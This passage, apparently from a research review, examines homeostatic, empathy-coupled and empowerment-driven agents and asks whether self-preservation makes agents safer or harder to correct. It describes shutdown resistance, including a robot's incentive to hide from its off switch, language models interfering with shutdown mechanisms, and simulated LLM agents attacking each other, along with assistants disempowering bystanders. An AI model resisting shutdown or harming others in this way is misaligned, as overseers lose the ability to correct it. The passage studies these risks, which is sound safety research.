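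Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the possessor. They call observing the partner's internal state "cognitive empathy" and being affected by that state "affective empathy".

| Condition | Observes the partner's energy | Counts the partner's drive as its own |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes |
| Full empathy | Yes | Yes |

Affective empathy is homeostatic coupling. The possessor's drive becomes

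D = D(possessor) + w × D(partner)

where w, the coupling weight, was 0.5. As in other homeostatic agents, the reward was the fall in D from one step to the next.

Yoshida and Man ran each condition 20 times, with rounds of up to 2,000 steps. Without coupling, the possessor rarely passed food and the rounds stayed short, even when it could observe that its partner was hungry. With coupling, both agents usually survived for a long time. A coupled possessor learned to pass food when its partner was hungry if it could observe the partner; otherwise it passed food very often, apparently more than the partner needed.

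The second world is a row of five positions, with the partner confined to the left end and food at the right end. The possessor has to fetch food and carry it across. Energy is now a continuous variable with a set point of 0. It falls by 0.003 per step and rises by 0.1 with each meal, and the round ends if either agent's energy leaves the range from −1 to 1. As in the first world, coupled possessors fed their partners and uncoupled possessors did not learn to help. Coupled possessors that could not observe the partner's energy fed it at widely varying energy levels.

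Helping takes very little time in this world. A delivery takes ten steps: one to pick up the food, four to cross, one to pass it and four to return. A meal lasts either agent about 33 steps, so the possessor has time to feed both, but the uncoupled possessors still let their partners starve.

In the third world, both agents move around a two-dimensional field and can collect, eat and share food. An agent whose energy drops below −0.7 cannot move and depends on the other to bring it food. While both can move, each also has a 1 in 2,000 chance per step of an accident that immobilises it immediately. Energy falls by 0.001 per step, so an injured agent has about 300 steps before it dies. Coupled agents learned to rescue each other. In one example, an agent collected a food pellet and brought it to its immobile partner, which could then move again. Uncoupled agents again failed to help.

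The third world is the most relevant to vulnerability. Yoshida and Man define a vulnerable body as one that becomes harder to look after as its condition worsens. In the first two worlds, a hungry possessor can eat and pass food just as well as a fed one, so its body is mortal but hardly vulnerable in this sense. In the third, an agent with low energy loses its ability to find food.

### What a meal is worth

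A short calculation shows why coupling matters so much in the first world. Yoshida and Man define the drive of each state as −ln P, where P is how desirable the state is. They set P to 0.95 for being fed and 0.05 for being hungry, so the drives are 0.05 and 3.00. Suppose the possessor is fed and its partner is hungry. Eating guarantees that the possessor will still be fed at the next step, whereas passing the food leaves the possessor with a 10% chance of being hungry.

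| Action | Possessor's expected drive | Partner's drive | Total at w = 0 | Total at w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.05 | 1.55 |
| Pass | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

Passing raises the possessor's own expected drive by 0.29 and lowers its partner's by 2.94, so it reduces the total if 2.94w is greater than 0.29, or w is above about 0.1. At w = 0, eating is always better, and observing the partner's hunger changes nothing because that hunger isn't counted in the total. If both agents are hungry, a possessor with w = 0.5 should feed itself first, since its own meal reduces the total by 2.94 and its partner's meal reduces it by only 1.47.

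The case for helping is stronger when later steps are counted. The possessor can make up for a missed meal at the next step, while a meal keeps its partner fed for ten steps on average. If the round continues, the coupling weight above which helping pays drops to roughly 0.01. Yoshida and Man tested only weights of 0 and 0.5, so their experiments do not show the smallest weight that would lead agents to help.

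The same calculation applies to a possessor that never gets hungry. Its only drive would come from its partner's hunger, so it would have no reason to keep food for itself. In this world, a helper's own hunger gives it a reason to keep food instead of sharing it. Yoshida and Man did not run this control, so nothing in their results suggests that a coupled agent helps *because* it is vulnerable.

Helping in these worlds therefore depended on a term that the designers added, because shared vulnerability and knowledge of another's need were not sufficient. Yoshida and Man conclude that helping requires some motivation beyond each agent's own homeostasis. Evolution might have supplied that motivation in animals. De Waal has proposed that prosocial behaviour could be based on tying one's own welfare to that of others.

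### A partner whose death cost nothing

These experiments were a weak test of whether self-interest can lead vulnerable agents to help. The partner's death ended the round for the possessor too, but drive reduction gives a satisfied agent almost nothing to lose by dying, as the lift-shaft example showed. The possessor therefore had little selfish reason to keep its partner fed.

In the first world, a possessor that always eats keeps its drive at 0.05. Its partner becomes hungry after ten steps on average, and the round ends about ten steps later. The possessor would have earned no further reward if the round had lasted another thousand steps.

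In the third world, a satisfied agent without coupling could even do better if the round ended before it had an accident. An accident moves its energy from 0 to −0.7, which raises its drive from 0 to 0.49 and reduces its reward by 49 at the scale Yoshida and Man used (k = 100). A rescue can return at most the same amount, and only later.

Suppose the possessor in the first world also received a bonus of 1 for every step it survived. At γ = 0.99, the discount rate in the experiments, these bonuses would be worth about 18 over a round of 20 steps and 100 over an indefinitely long life. The occasional risk of a hungry step would reduce its return by far less than this difference, so the possessor should feed its partner without any coupling.

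This would be helping out of self-interest, which Christov-Moore and colleagues expect of an agent that values its own future. Yoshida and Man's uncoupled agents did not value their own futures, so the experiments do not test that argument. They show that agents with this particular reward needed coupling in order to help, which is a narrower conclusion than Yoshida and Man's.

A better test would give the possessor the survival bonus and let it survive its partner's death in half of the runs. Its help would be self-interested if it fed its partner only when their lives depended on each other, but would need another explanation if it still did so when the partner's death did not affect it.

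### Reading a partner's expressions

In the experiments described so far, whenever the possessor observed its partner or counted the partner's drive, the program gave it the partner's exact energy level. Animals have to judge each other's condition from outward signs. Yoshida and Man (2025) replaced this direct access with expressions that the possessor had to learn to read.

A small neural network with fixed random weights converted each agent's internal state into a visible "expression", a set of five numbers. Both agents had the same network. The possessor could observe its own energy and expression, and used these pairs to train a decoder, a second network that estimated energy from expression. It then applied the decoder to its partner's expression and used the estimated energy to calculate the partner's drive.

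The table gives the average number of steps for which both agents survived in the row of five positions, over 20 trials per condition.

| Condition | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, observes the expression | 356 | 368 |
| Cognitive, observes the decoded energy | 342 | 295 |
| Affective | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Full, observes the expression | 2,625 | 1,125 |
| Full, observes the decoded energy | 2,812 | 1,182 |

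A partner that starts at its set point and never eats lasts 333 steps, so possessors that only observed their partners did about as well as if they had ignored them. Coupling made a very large difference. Adding observation to coupling raised the result from 2,147 to 2,812 steps, but this further gain is less certain because the margins of error, 558 and 368 steps respectively, make the two ranges overlap.

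Agents with untrained decoders helped their partners more than one would expect. The decoders' output changed when the partner ate, even though it did not accurately estimate the partner's energy, and this change may have given some possessors an incentive to feed the partner. Yoshida and Man found no such effect in the simpler world, where agents were either fed or hungry. They suggest that continuous energy levels could explain the difference, but they did not establish the cause.

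In this experiment, the possessor learned from its own body to recognise hunger, which partly supports Christov-Moore and colleagues' argument that an agent can use a model of its own body to represent other bodies. But possessors that observed the decoded energy without coupling still let their partners starve, so recognising the need did not by itself lead them to help.

The method also relies on the agents having similar bodies. Suppose the parcel robot shows a red light when its battery is low, and another manufacturer's robot shows one when it is fully charged. A decoder that the parcel robot had trained on itself would mistake the other robot's full battery for a low one. In the row of five positions, such a mistake could be fatal, because agents die from overfeeding as well as from starvation. Yoshida and Man assumed some physiological similarity and did not test agents whose expressions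 differed. A robot could safely interpret a person's expressions this way only if it produced its own in much the same way as a person does.

Another weakness of coupling to an expression is that the helper's reward depends on how well its partner appears to be, so a helper that could change the expression directly would not need to feed the partner. Yoshida and Man's agents could not do this, because a partner's expression always followed from its energy.

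### Opening a fence for a pet

The maximum occupancy principle, which rewards agents for varied actions and results, may produce helping as a by-product. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues put an agent and a "pet" in a five-by-five arena with a fence down the middle. The agent could always cross the fence, but the pet could cross only when the fence was open. The agent could open or close it with a lever in one corner. The pet moved at random, and neither had an energy store or could die.

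As before, β is the weight the agent gives to unpredictable results, and α, the weight it gives to its own actions, is fixed at 1. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tried values of β from 0 to 1 and ran 70 simulations of 2,000 steps for each value. At β = 0, the fence was open about half the time. The agent had no preference about the fence, but pulling the lever was one more available action whenever it visited that corner. At β = 1, the agent left the fence open nearly all the time and the pet roamed the whole arena.

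The agent gives up some of its own freedom of action by leaving the lever alone, and the pet gains freedom of movement. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe this as a basic form of altruism, but the agent's reward depends on how unpredictable the pet's next position is rather than on the pet's freedom itself.

Suppose the pet is beside the closed fence, halfway up the arena. It can stay still or move to any of five neighbouring squares, so the entropy of its next position is ln 6, or 1.79. Opening the fence adds three squares and raises the entropy to ln 9, or 2.20. The agent would gain the same amount by opening the fence for a leaf that blew about in the same random way.

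The difference is clearer when the pet has a goal. If the pet always took the same route to its food bowl, its movements would be perfectly predictable and would add nothing to the agent's reward, so the agent would have no reason to open the fence even if the bowl was on the other side. The agent could also prefer a frightened pet running in all directions to a contented one asleep.

The simplest explanation for the open fence is that agents with a positive β prefer unpredictability. In the same paper, such agents were drawn to the noisy room and the unreliable half of the cart's track, where nobody else could benefit. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also added slight noise to a simulated four-legged robot's movements on one half of a field, and robots with a positive β preferred that half.

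The by-product could still be valuable in some worlds. A dead pet does not move, so an agent with a positive β might learn to feed a pet that could starve. But the agent would stop helping whenever improving the pet's welfare did not also make the pet more unpredictable.

### Giving another agent more control

An objective that rewards the other agent's control over its surroundings avoids some of these problems. Salge and Polani propose that a robot should act to increase a person's empowerment, which is how much the person's actions can influence what they later observe. If the parcel robot blocks one of the four exits from a crossing, a person at the crossing can leave by three, and their one-step empowerment is ln 3, or 1.10. Moving aside raises that to ln 4, or 1.39, so the robot has a reason to move even if it does not know which exit the person wants.

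Salge and Polani intend this as part of a replacement for Isaac Asimov's fictional three laws of robotics, which require robots to protect people, obey them and preserve themselves, in that order of priority. They replace protection with maximising the person's empowerment, and self-preservation with maximising the robot's own. They replace obedience with "transfer empowerment", the influence that the person's actions can have on what the robot observes. Maximising transfer empowerment gives the robot a reason to stay where the person can affect it and to respond reliably to what they do.

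In one simulation, a laser blocks a person's path but cannot harm the robot. The person has the most empowerment when the robot stands in the beam and lets them through. The robot would have a reason to do this only when the person is close enough to pass. It would also avoid standing right beside the person, where it would be in the way.

The same ideas have guided a computer-controlled companion in a dungeon game. When enemies threatened both the companion and the player, the companion saved itself first, because the player had more health, and then killed the enemies. But a companion driven only by its own empowerment would not follow the player into a narrow corridor, where it would have had fewer options. It also kept out of the player's line of fire, because it assumed the player was as likely to shoot it as to take any other action. The designers made it do this less by having it assume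 the player would not kill it.

These examples show that seeking control can lead an agent to avoid others. An empowerment-driven robot tends to avoid people whose movements it cannot predict, whereas an occupancy-driven agent with a positive β may seek them out. Neither response depends on what those people need. Salge and Polani also point out that control over something shared is limited, because if one agent controls it completely, the other has no control over it.

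In Salge and Polani's examples, the agent considers only a few steps ahead. A robot that maximised someone's freedom over the next three steps might remove a safety barrier that protected them over the next year. Salge and Polani compare this trade-off to environmental laws, which prevent later damage by restricting what people can do now. They present their simulations as proofs of principle and do not claim that their rules fully account for ethical behaviour.

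### Bystanders

Helping one agent can harm another. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested this with a version of assistance via empowerment, a method that Yuqing Du and colleagues introduced in 2020. The assistant learns to increase a user's empowerment without having to work out the user's goals.

Yang and colleagues put a user, a bystander and an assistant in a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walked towards a goal, which moved whenever they reached it. The assistant received reward only for helping the user. Yang and colleagues counted the bystander as disempowered if its empowerment was lower than when the assistant acted at random.

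They tested assistants with four levels of ability in 100 random layouts each. They also tested assistants that inferred the user's goal and helped the user reach it.

| What the assistant could do | Bystander disempowered when maximising the user's empowerment | Bystander disempowered when pursuing the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
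| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some of the harm came from direct obstruction. One assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on it for the rest of the round. Another left a bystander trapped in a corner because freeing it would not have helped the user. Assistants pursuing the user's goal often froze the bystander when it came near, perhaps because they treated its movements as interference.

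These rates include any loss of empowerment, however small, so an assistant whose effect on the bystander was as likely to be good as bad would reach about 50%. The 27–56% for empowerment therefore shows that such harm is common, but not that helping the user usually causes it. The layouts may also have made harm more likely. Boxes surrounded the user at the start, while the bystander had a clear path, so the bystander had more empowerment to lose when boxes moved.

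Stronger evidence comes from 110 further layouts in which agents had to collect a key before entering the goal. The assistant that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In those 106 layouts, the new assistant raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached its goals less often.

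Adding up empowerment in this way resembles homeostatic coupling, and the designer must likewise decide how much weight to give each agent. Any agent the designer leaves out gets no weight, so a parcel robot coupled to one other robot would have no more reason to rescue a third than an uncoupled robot would.

Yang and colleagues' assistants learned to help their users even though they had no needs of their own and could not die, so an agent does not need a vulnerable body to behave prosocially. Concern for others could even lead to self-maintenance. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024) proposes a robot built to minimise harm to people, which might learn to protect itself because it has to exist to do its job. This reverses the order that Christov-Moore and colleagues propose, although the idea has not gone beyond toy examples.

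### Living in a group

Agents might also benefit from one another without trying to help. In *[Social] Allostasis*, Khan (2025) simulated groups of six artificial animals that needed both food and contact. Each animal had an energy level and a "socialness" level, each with its own set point, and acted on the more pressing need, taking into account what was nearby. To meet its need for contact, an animal groomed another, usually the highest-ranking one it could see.

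Using "allostasis" in Sterling's sense, in which the set points themselves move, Khan compared three types of animal:

- Homeostatic animals had fixed set points.
- Allostatic animals had a stress signal, modelled on the hormone cortisol, that rose when their needs went unmet and resources were scarce. As it rose, it lowered their set point for energy.
- Social allostatic animals also had a signal modelled on oxytocin, which rose with grooming. It made them slower to become stressed and less sensitive to differences in rank.

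The animals lived in worlds where food was constant, changed gradually or changed abruptly. Khan ran each combination 24 times for 30,000 steps. On average, the social allostatic animals lived about 29% longer than the homeostatic ones and 19% longer than the allostatic ones. Their advantage grew as food became more variable.

Grooming counts as prosocial here because it also raises the groomed animal's oxytocin-like signal, though by half as much as the groomer's. But the groomer acts to satisfy its own need for contact, so the benefit to the other animal is a by-product. Khan also wrote the rules for grooming in advance, so the experiment does not show that animals with bodily needs would learn to groom. Khan measured survival and did not record how much any animal helped another.

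Under Khan's rules, an animal whose stress signal passes a threshold may also attack lower-ranking animals, which raises the victims' stress. Grooming makes attacks less likely by raising the threshold. Khan reports that the average threshold fell to 0.45 in the world with abrupt changes, which would make attacks more likely, but the published formula cannot produce a value below 0.5. The reported average might include animals that had died.

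It is unclear why changing the set point for energy helped the animals survive. Animals that settled for less energy might have left more food for the others, but Khan reports mainly group averages, which cannot show whether this happened.

### When there is not enough food

Food never ran out in Yoshida and Man's worlds, so a helper could lose a turn or some time but never had to give away the last meal. Helping is harder when food is scarce, because anything one agent eats is no longer available to the others.

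Suppose one meal of 0.1 is left, on the same energy scale as in the row of five positions, with D = x², k = 100 and w = 0.5. A possessor at −0.2 would earn a reward of 3 by eating it. Passing it to a partner at −0.35 would earn the same, so the possessor should pass the meal only if its partner is below −0.35. If both are close to death at −0.9, the possessor should eat, because eating earns 17 and passing earns 8.5. With a weight below 1, a coupled agent therefore shares with a partner whose need is sufficiently greater than its own, but eats the meal itself when their needs are equal.

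Sharing food equally can also kill both agents. Suppose one meal arrives every 33 steps, just enough to sustain one agent. If two agents start at their set points and split the food equally, each loses energy at half the normal rate, and both die after about 667 steps. If one takes everything, the other dies after 333 steps and the first can live indefinitely. Which outcome is better depends on how the designer weighs the agents' drives and their deaths, so coupling does not determine it.

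An uncoupled agent that valued its own survival would have a reason to let the other agent starve, or to drive it away from the food, because the other agent would be a threat to its survival. For example, a parcel robot might rescue a second robot that opens doors for it, but keep that robot away from the charger during a power shortage.

Khan's animals come closest to this situation, because six of them sometimes had to compete for a single food source. But their aggression followed a rule that Khan had written, so it does not show what they would have learned to do. An experimenter could test this by varying the amount of food available while training agents that value survival, and recording when they share, hoard or attack.

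## Whether self-preservation makes agents safer or harder to correct

An agent that would drive a rival away from scarce food might also resist a person who tried to switch it off. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* nevertheless argues that mortal agents would be safer than today's systems. Researchers who study shutdown have reasons to expect an agent that values its own future to be less safe.

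### Why a mortal agent might be careful

According to the paper, an agent that has experienced irreversible losses should become cautious about drastic decisions in general and turn down gambles that offer a high reward but close off future options. This caution would come from the agent's own motivation, so it could apply even in situations that no written rule covers.

An agent that avoids actions that would limit what it can do later is protecting its own options, which may not be the ones people care about. Suppose a parcel robot can take a short cut through an artist's studio, where it may knock over a clay sculpture. The damage would be permanent, but it would not limit anything the robot might do later, so this caution gives it no reason to avoid the studio. Permanent shutdown would end all of the robot's options, so the same caution gives it a reason to avoid being switched off.

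An embodied agent also depends on its surroundings, which should give it a stake in the world that a system optimising abstractions lacks. However, that stake extends only to what the agent needs. The parcel robot needs electricity, clear floors and a moderate temperature, so it would share people's interest in a reliable power grid. It does not need food or oxygen, so it would not share their interest in a breathable atmosphere, and air without oxygen would slow the corrosion of its parts.

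The paper gives most weight to a third benefit, that people could understand such an agent's motives. Machines that became powerful without ever facing the conditions of living things might have goals alien to us, whereas a machine that runs down and can die would have familiar reasons for what it does. This would help a supervisor predict its behaviour, but motives that people understand can still lead to harm, as when a burglar steals for money.

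### Empathy as a restraint

*Preventing antisocial robots* (Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues, 2023) proposes combining vulnerability with empathy to restrain robots from doing harm. Antonio Damasio, who worked on the proposal, explains the reasoning in Margaret Crable's University of Southern California article *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* Human sociopaths can learn to recognise emotions and respond appropriately without caring about anyone. A chatbot that produces sympathetic replies may be similar, but it also does not fear for itself. Damasio thinks an empathic AI must "plan and behave as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

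The proposal needs the agent to be vulnerable, because an agent cannot treat another's injury like its own if nothing can injure it. It is harder to connect that vulnerability to how the agent treats others. Crable describes a design in which bad actions upset internal variables that represent the AI's health, and good actions stabilise them. If the designer decides which actions upset the variables, "health" is just another name for a penalty, and the designer still has to anticipate the bad actions. Jonas Kaplan, a neuroscientist quoted in the same article, says that nobody can do this for every decision a flexible system might make.

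Homeostatic coupling needs no such list, but a designer still has to build it in. At the end of their paper, Man and colleagues raise the danger of robots optimised for self-preservation, and suggest giving them further feelings so that they can understand the self-interest of others. The safety of the design then depends on the empathy working, because a robot with self-preservation but no empathy could be more dangerous than a robot with neither.

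### The incentive to avoid shutdown

An agent is corrigible if it tolerates or helps with people's attempts to correct it or switch it off. Under the definition Nate Soares and colleagues gave in 2015, a corrigible agent also does not deceive or manipulate its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and keeps itself correctable as it changes.

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents with very different goals would have reasons to protect themselves and acquire resources. Nick Bostrom developed the argument in 2012. Stuart Russell's short version, quoted in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), is that "you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead". Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the reasoning in three steps:

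1. For a wide range of goals and situations, an agent is more likely to achieve its goal if it survives.
2. Agents with such goals are therefore likely to try to survive.
3. Avoiding shutdown is a way of surviving, so they are likely to avoid shutdown.

Elliott Thornley proved a more precise version in 2024. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone will press the parcel robot's off switch. The robot can reduce the chance to 10% by hiding, or raise it to 90% by asking a passer-by to press the switch. If the robot values carrying on at 10 and being off at 0, the expected value is 5 for leaving the switch alone, 9 for hiding and 1 for asking. If it values carrying on at −10, asking is best. The result requires the agent to care only about what happens afterwards, not about whether it interfered with the switch.

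The returns from the lift-shaft example, again at γ = 0.9, therefore also show what each objective would lead the robot to do here.

| What the robot receives | Value of carrying on | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per step for delivering parcels | 10 | Hide |
| A bonus of 1 for each step alive | 10 | Hide |
| Maximum occupancy reward | 10.99 | Hide |
| Drive reduction, when hungry and beside a charger | 24 | Hide |
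| Drive reduction, when already at its set point | −1 | Ask someone to press the switch |
| A penalty for its drive at every step | −10 | Ask someone to press the switch |

The incentive to hide from shutdown is not specific to embodiment, since a reward for delivering parcels is enough to create it. Some homeostatic objectives do not create it, but they can lead a robot to ask for shutdown whenever its battery is comfortably full. Such a robot is of little use, and Thornley's definition of the shutdown problem requires an agent neither to prevent nor to cause the pressing of the switch. Adding a survival bonus or a reward for empowerment could make the robot value staying on, but either would also give it a reason to hide.

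The power-seeking theorems of Alexander Turner and colleagues, which Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar extended in 2023, concern agents whose goals nobody knows exactly. Suppose a robot enters an unfamiliar building, where it can switch itself off or go to one of three rooms and stay there. If we can't tell from its training how it values these four outcomes, each is equally likely to be its favourite. A robot that cares enough about the distant future then avoids shutdown in three cases out of four. If one corridor leads to two of the rooms and another to only one, the robot is also twice as likely to prefer the first corridor. A key or money would give the robot access to more rooms, so the same reasoning implies that agents will gather resources.

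Thorstad objects that training gives clues about how a model will behave in new situations. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake will probably not steal an albino one, even if it has never encountered one. This is a good objection to treating every possible goal as equally likely. It is less reassuring about mortal agents, because their designers would deliberately give them a reason to continue existing.

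### What a request to stop can change

Thorstad also argues that agents may respond differently once a person asks them to stop, because the request is evidence that something is wrong. Suppose carrying on is normally worth 10 to the parcel robot. After the request, the robot estimates a 20% chance that carrying on will injure someone, an outcome worth −100 under its objective. Carrying on is now worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, so the robot accepts shutdown.

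This works only if the robot's objective counts injuries to people. If the robot values only its own charge and survival, the injury counts as zero and carrying on is still worth 10. Thorstad accepts that an agent with little concern for human preferences would ignore a request, but thinks advocates of the shutdown argument must show that future agents will be like this. A purely homeostatic agent would be like this unless its designer coupled it to people.

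*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* concedes that an agent motivated to persist might resist shutdown or correction. It argues that an agent powerful enough to reshape the world, but with no stake in it, may be more dangerous. That comparison leaves out a third option, an agent designed to accept shutdown. The paper also argues that vulnerable agents may accept correction more readily because they share priorities with people, but this assumes that the priorities stay compatible even when a person wants to turn the agent off.

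*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) presents one of several such designs, which keeps safety objectives separate from the performance reward and gives them priority. It proves that an agent with these objectives is corrigible in a simplified off-switch game, and limits the chance of a violation when the agent has learned them imperfectly. The proof is a counterexample to the idea that any goal leads an agent to resist correction.

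Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), whose work Thorstad discusses, took another approach. They trained simulated agents to collect coins efficiently but to have no preference between shorter and longer lives. In one of Thorstad's examples, an agent can press a button to extend its life from two steps to five, which gives it time to reach more coins. It presses the button only half the time, however many coins the longer life would bring. *Existential Indifference* (2026) goes further and proposes an AI that cannot include its own existence in its reasoning about how to achieve its goals.

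Both ideas are hard to apply to a robot that has to look after itself. Recharging extends its life, so a robot with no preference for a longer life has no reason to recharge. A robot that could not consider whether it would still be running tomorrow would also struggle to plan a trip to the charger.

A designer could try to make the robot treat a flat battery differently from being switched off by a person. For example, when someone switched it off, the robot could receive a final reward equal to the return it had expected from continuing to run. It would get no such reward if its battery ran flat, so it would still have a reason to recharge, but not to hide from someone who wanted to switch it off. However, it would also have no reason to repair a broken off switch, which Soares and colleagues' fuller definition of corrigibility requires.

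### Goals with an upper limit

Roland Pihlakas, in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, argues that homeostatic goals make extreme behaviour less likely because they can be satisfied. An agent built to maximise paperclips always has a reason to make another, whereas one with a target of 100 can stop. With several such goals, the agent should turn to whichever is furthest from its target instead of pushing one to an extreme. Pihlakas adds that an agent that has met its targets has little reason to resist new ones, especially if its goals include being agreeable and not harming its operators.

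An agent still has to learn when it has had enough. *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) tested this in small grid worlds where agents could sense how full they were. It trained three standard learning algorithms, each with three kinds of network, for about a million steps per task, then tested them on new layouts. The table shows average scores over 400-step test episodes.

| Task | Random actions | Best trained algorithm | GPT-4o-mini | Hand-written rules |
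|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect as much food as possible | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Eat neither too little nor too much | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Balance food and drink | −181.76 | −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |
| Share one food source | −87.45 | −81.79 | 11.35 | 41.50 |

The best algorithm collected food almost perfectly, but did no better than random actions when it also had to avoid overeating. The hand-written rules show that this second task was possible. Keeping the layout the same in training and testing raised the best score on it only to −72.91. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024, had one trial per task, so its scores are less reliable.

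These failures may come more from the algorithms and the scoring than from homeostatic goals, since Yoshida's agents with a memory did learn to avoid both starving and overeating. The failures still show that writing a bounded goal into the reward does not guarantee moderate behaviour. Pihlakas has only planned tests of corrigibility, so the claim that bounded goals make agents easier to correct is still untested in these worlds.

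*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) found a related problem in language models. The models understood their targets and often behaved sensibly for many steps, but then drifted into ignoring the targets or maximising a single goal.

### Wanting ever more certainty

Even an agent that pursues a bounded goal correctly may do extreme things to secure it. Suppose the parcel robot's only goal is to keep its charge in range. Running flat would lower its utility by 100, and there is a 10% chance that it will run flat in the coming year. Each spare battery it collects divides that chance by ten.

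| Spare batteries | Chance of running flat | Expected penalty | Gain from the latest spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10 | – |
| 1 | 1% | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.01% | 0.01 | 0.09 |

Every spare battery helps a little, so if collecting them takes no effort, the robot never stops. If the effort carries a penalty of 0.5 per spare, it stops at two. If running flat would carry a penalty of 10,000, it stops at four. How many it collects depends on how bad failure would be and how heavily effort is penalised, even though its target charge never changes.

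A commenter on Pihlakas's post pointed out that an agent that avoids effort might find a way around that limit. An AI that wanted exactly 100 paperclips, but was too "lazy" to guard them obsessively, could make a copy of itself that wasn't lazy. The copy would work tirelessly to raise the chance of having 100 paperclips from 99.99% to 99.9999%.

Pihlakas accepts that this could happen, and describes homeostasis as necessary for safety but not sufficient. He replies that making such a copy has drawbacks, that the original agent should be responsible for what the copy does, and that an agent with many goals would stop fortifying one of them when the others needed attention. But the agent will take damage into account only if its other goals cover it. A robot with set points for charge and temperature could fill an office with stolen batteries while keeping both at the right level. A goal of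 not harming people would discourage the theft, but the safety would then come from that goal, which does not have to come from having a body.

### Language models that avoid shutdown

A system does not need a body to avoid shutdown. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) found that some language models interfered with a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs, even when explicitly told not to.

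Researchers at Palisade Research think a drive to finish the task explains the models' resistance better than a will to survive, according to ScienceAlert. A follow-up by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda at Google DeepMind supports this explanation. Thorstad reports that three models stopped resisting when the instructions explained how to comply. They also stopped when told that a more capable system was about to replace them, which should have increased their resistance if they had valued their own survival.

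A model that keeps running only to finish a task has no reason to continue once the task is done or once obeying matters more than finishing. A built-in reward for survival gives an agent a reason to keep running whatever happens to the task.

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) tested language models that had simulated bodies. Moving and waiting both used energy, and an agent that ran out died. The instructions described the world and the possible actions but did not tell the agents to survive. In one test, two agents with little energy stood next to each other in a world without food.

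| Model | Trials with an attack | Trials with sharing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83% |

All the agents were equally vulnerable, so vulnerability did not determine whether they attacked or shared. When the instructions called the situation a game, GPT-4o attacked in only 17% of trials. The percentages are consistent with just six trials per condition, so the exact rates are uncertain.

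In another test, the agents had to fetch treasure. GPT-4o always followed the instruction when the path was safe, but did so in only a third of trials when the path crossed lethal poison. Even the agents that always complied made only about half as much progress on the poisoned path as on the safe one, presumably because the poison killed them. So although GPT-4o seems to have put survival before the task, crossing the poison may not have achieved the task either.

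Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the models learned survival-oriented habits from their training data. *Existential Indifference* similarly attributes self-preserving behaviour in language models to text written by people, who have a strong instinct to survive. If so, withholding a body from an AI does not ensure that it will accept shutdown. Giving it bodily needs and a reward for survival would add a motive to resist, beyond any it had acquired from its task or training data.

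### Whether a system with needs could be harmed

If a machine's needs matter to the machine itself, shutting it down or leaving those needs unmet could be wrong for the machine's own sake. Man and colleagues describe feelings, in organisms that have minds, as the mental expression of how well the body is doing. Man and Damasio hope to build machines with something equivalent. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* likewise aims at a machine that is a "who", for whom its own condition matters. Anyone who thinks such a machine is possible has good reason to think it could be harmed, because its life could go badly from its own point of view.

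A sceptic can reply that such a need is only a variable with a target. When the parcel robot's charge is 0.5 below its set point, its drive is 0.25, but nothing in the theory implies that the robot feels pain. A thermostat also detects that a room is too cold and turns on the heating, and few people think it suffers. Man and colleagues' description of feelings applies only to organisms that can form mental states, so regulating a variable is not by itself enough for feeling.

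The agents in these experiments probably cannot suffer, since most have only a few internal variables and a small network. It would be harder to rule out suffering in a machine that modelled its own body in detail and forecast its own decline. Training such a machine through thousands of simulated deaths might be cruel, and people might hesitate to switch it off even when they had good reason to.
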